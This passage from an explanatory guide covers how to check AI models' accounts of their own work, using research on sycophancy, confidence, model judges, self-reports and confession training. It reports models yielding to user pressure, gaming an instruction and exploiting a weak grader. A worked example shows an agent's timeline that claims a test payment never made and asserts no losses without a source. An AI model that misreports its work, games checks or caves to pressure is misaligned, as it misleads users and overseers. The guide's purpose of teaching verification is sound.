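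She has to repeat this test, because a model's choice can vary by chance. Suppose the model prefers the first applicant in 8 of 10 chats with her remark and in 3 of 10 without it. If the remark made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time. With 16 of 20 and 6 of 20, the figure is about 0.4%, so she can be fairly sure that her remark matters. She should also try a harmless remark of similar length, in case any extra sentence would have had the same effect.

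Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, show how this test can rule out a plausible reason. They asked eight current models a question and then pressed a particular answer on them in three further messages. The sentence pressing the answer was always the same. In some conversations a fallacious appeal to authority or popularity came before it, in others an emotional plea, and in others nothing. The models accepted the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations with repetition alone, 12.9% with a fallacious appeal and 13.2% with an emotional plea. The fallacies as a group added nothing to the effect of repeating the answer, although most people would have believed a model that said it gave way because the user cited an expert.

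The test can also miss a real cause. If the first applicant has both more experience and better references, removing the references may not change the model's choice, even though they would have been enough on their own. The result also shows only how the model tends to choose, not why it made one particular choice.

### Confidence, citations and second opinions

A model's stated confidence is hard to interpret. In Tran's conversations, Qwen2.5-7B stated lower confidence as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy stayed the same or rose. The probability it gave to the words of its answer often rose in the same messages. These two signals and two others that Tran measured disagreed so often that he doubts they measure a single underlying confidence. Giving the model the option to abstain was not much more informative. It abstained on 94% of the persistent errors, but also on 62% of the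 answers that were right and had stayed right, so an abstention was only about 1.5 times as likely when the model was wrong.

A model's citation gives the reader a place to look, but it isn't evidence for the claim until she has checked that the source exists, that it contains the claim, and that its author had some way of knowing.

A second model can check an account faster than any person, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model that grades against its own answers marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrates more accurate ones because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own are wrong.

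Using more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. If every pair had this correlation, an average of the ten verdicts would be about as precise as an average of

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

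More encouragingly, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. These were open questions, which have many possible wrong answers, so two models seldom give the same one by accident. Two models that can only judge an answer "true" or "false" can easily make the same mistake. It is therefore better to ask a second model the original question, without showing it the first model's answer, than to ask whether that answer is right.

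A model judge is more useful if it also receives the records, because it can then help trace the claims. Its verdicts still need checking, since the judge that compared coding agents' reports with their logs accepted more than half of the claims that a human had found unsupported.

### Asking the model whether it told the truth

Asking the model whether its account is true, which is most people's first idea, may not be a reliable test. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models said they would behave in described situations with what they did. The correlation was only 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behaviour.

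Models also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four bad habits it hadn't been trained to have, such as promoting itself, in answer to 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in 0–2.5%. Some of these confessions may have been true, because one of the four habits was inventing citations, which most models do now and then.

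Pressing a model harder is an unreliable test, because the model may withdraw a true claim. Yang et al. tested eight models, which accepted a wrong answer from the user in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts and 29.7% of those about difficult logic puzzles. A model gave way 3.5% of the time on puzzles it could reliably solve and 35.5% of the time on those it couldn't solve. When the researchers allowed two of the models to reason at length, neither gave way on any puzzle.

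In these experiments, the model was thus about ten times as likely to retract its answer when it had no reliable one. A retraction is therefore some evidence that the first answer was a guess, but no evidence for the user's alternative, which was wrong in all of these conversations. It is better to challenge an answer by asking how the model could know it than by suggesting another.

### Training a model to confess

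OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make such questions more useful. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, it received an instruction to write a confession listing what the answer was supposed to achieve, assessing whether it had done so, and mentioning any doubts. During training, a separate grader scored the confession only for honesty. That score had no effect on the reward for the answer, so the model could admit to cheating without losing the reward it had gained by cheating.

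In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put 12 or 18 in brackets after each sentence, whatever the real count was. In its confession, it admitted that the sentences didn't have the required lengths.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This is apparently a share of all answers, not of violations, so it doesn't measure how often the model confessed when it broke an instruction. If the model broke an instruction in half of its answers, it hid or missed about 9% of its violations, but if it did so in only a tenth, it hid or missed 44%. The lower figure is probably closer, since the tests were meant to provoke violations.

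OpenAI also trained a model with a grader that was easy to fool. The answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, but the confessions became more accurate, even though the same grader scored them. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince a grader.

Confessions may work well for shortcuts that leave evidence in the model's context, such as not running a test. They do little for errors the model can't detect, and OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion. If a model wrongly gives 1874 as the year of the mill fire but detects no broken instruction, it has nothing to confess. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and adds that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. The method also depends on training, so typing "be honest" into an ordinary chat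 program doesn't produce this kind of confession.

### How accounts affect their readers

People will only use these tests if they doubt an account, and they are less likely to doubt one that is well written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports experiments in which people generally overestimated how likely a model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

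A tool that warns readers about errors can change their confidence without improving their judgement. If a label lowers a reader's trust in every answer by ten points, she is less overconfident on average but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded a model's explanations to reflect its internal confidence, people's confidence in the answers came closer to the model's, and they also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewording can't help with errors the model is confident about, because the new wording would reassure readers and mislead them.

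An account can also change what a reader remembers. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), people answered questions about a robbery they had watched. Some of the questions were misleading, and one group answered them in conversation with a chatbot that confirmed wrong answers and elaborated on them. This produced false memories in 36.4% of responses, compared with 26.8% for a chatbot with a fixed script and 21.6% for a written survey with misleading questions. A week later, the figure for the first chatbot was 36.8%.

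The researchers designed the chatbot to mislead people, so ordinary chatbots will probably do less damage. But an ordinary chatbot could still confirm a false detail by mistake, in the same way. Anyone who saw an event should write down what they remember before reading a model's version. The police officer with a draft report could then compare it with her own notes.

### Testing a timeline of one night

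Suppose that a small theatre's website stops taking payments one night and an agent repairs it. In the morning, the manager finds this timeline:

- 02:10: Payments stopped working because a security certificate had expired.
- 02:20: I renewed the certificate and restarted the payment service.
- 02:31: I made a test payment, which succeeded.
- No customer lost money.

She first asks the theatre's engineer what the agent had access to. It could read the server's log and run commands, but it couldn't see the bank's records or the list of tickets sold, so it had no basis for the last line. She then compares each claim with the server's log and the agent's log, which are both on a machine where the agent can't change anything.

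| Claim | What the logs contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped at 02:10 | First failed payment at 01:52, alarm at 02:10 | Contradicted |
| An expired certificate was the cause | The certificate expired at midnight | Without source |
| The agent renewed the certificate and restarted the service at 02:20 | Both commands at 02:20 | Supported |
| A test payment succeeded at 02:31 | A request for the service's status page, but no payment | Contradicted |
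| No customer lost money | Nothing about customers' accounts | Without source |

The bank's records, which don't depend on the agent, show that payments stopped at 01:52 and resumed at 02:21. They also show three charges just before the failure, and the theatre never issued tickets for them, so the last line is false as well as unsupported.

The cause is still unclear. The manager gives the server's log to the model in ten new chats and asks when payments stopped and why. All ten answers give 02:10, probably because the alarm is the most prominent entry. The semantic entropy is therefore 0, even though the answer is wrong. On the cause, four answers name the certificate, three a full disk and three a lost connection to the bank. The semantic entropy here is 1.09 nats, so she concludes that the certificate was a guess.

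The engineer then tests the supposed cause on a copy of the website. She installs an expired certificate, and payments still go through. When she fills the disk, payments fail, and restarting the service clears the temporary files and fixes the problem. This shows only that a full disk could have caused the original failure, so she checks a separate record of disk space and finds that the disk was full from 01:51 until the restart.

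When the manager also asks the model about its timeline, it reports 95% confidence that the timeline is correct. A second model, shown only the timeline, rates it clear and consistent. When she objects that there was no test payment, the first model apologises and withdraws that claim, but it also withdraws its true claim that it restarted the service. She doesn't change the verdicts in her table, and she writes her own version of events. Payments failed from 01:52 to 02:21 because a disk was full, and restarting the service fixed it. Renewing the certificate had nothing to do with the repair, nobody made a test payment, and the theatre owes three people their tickets or their money.
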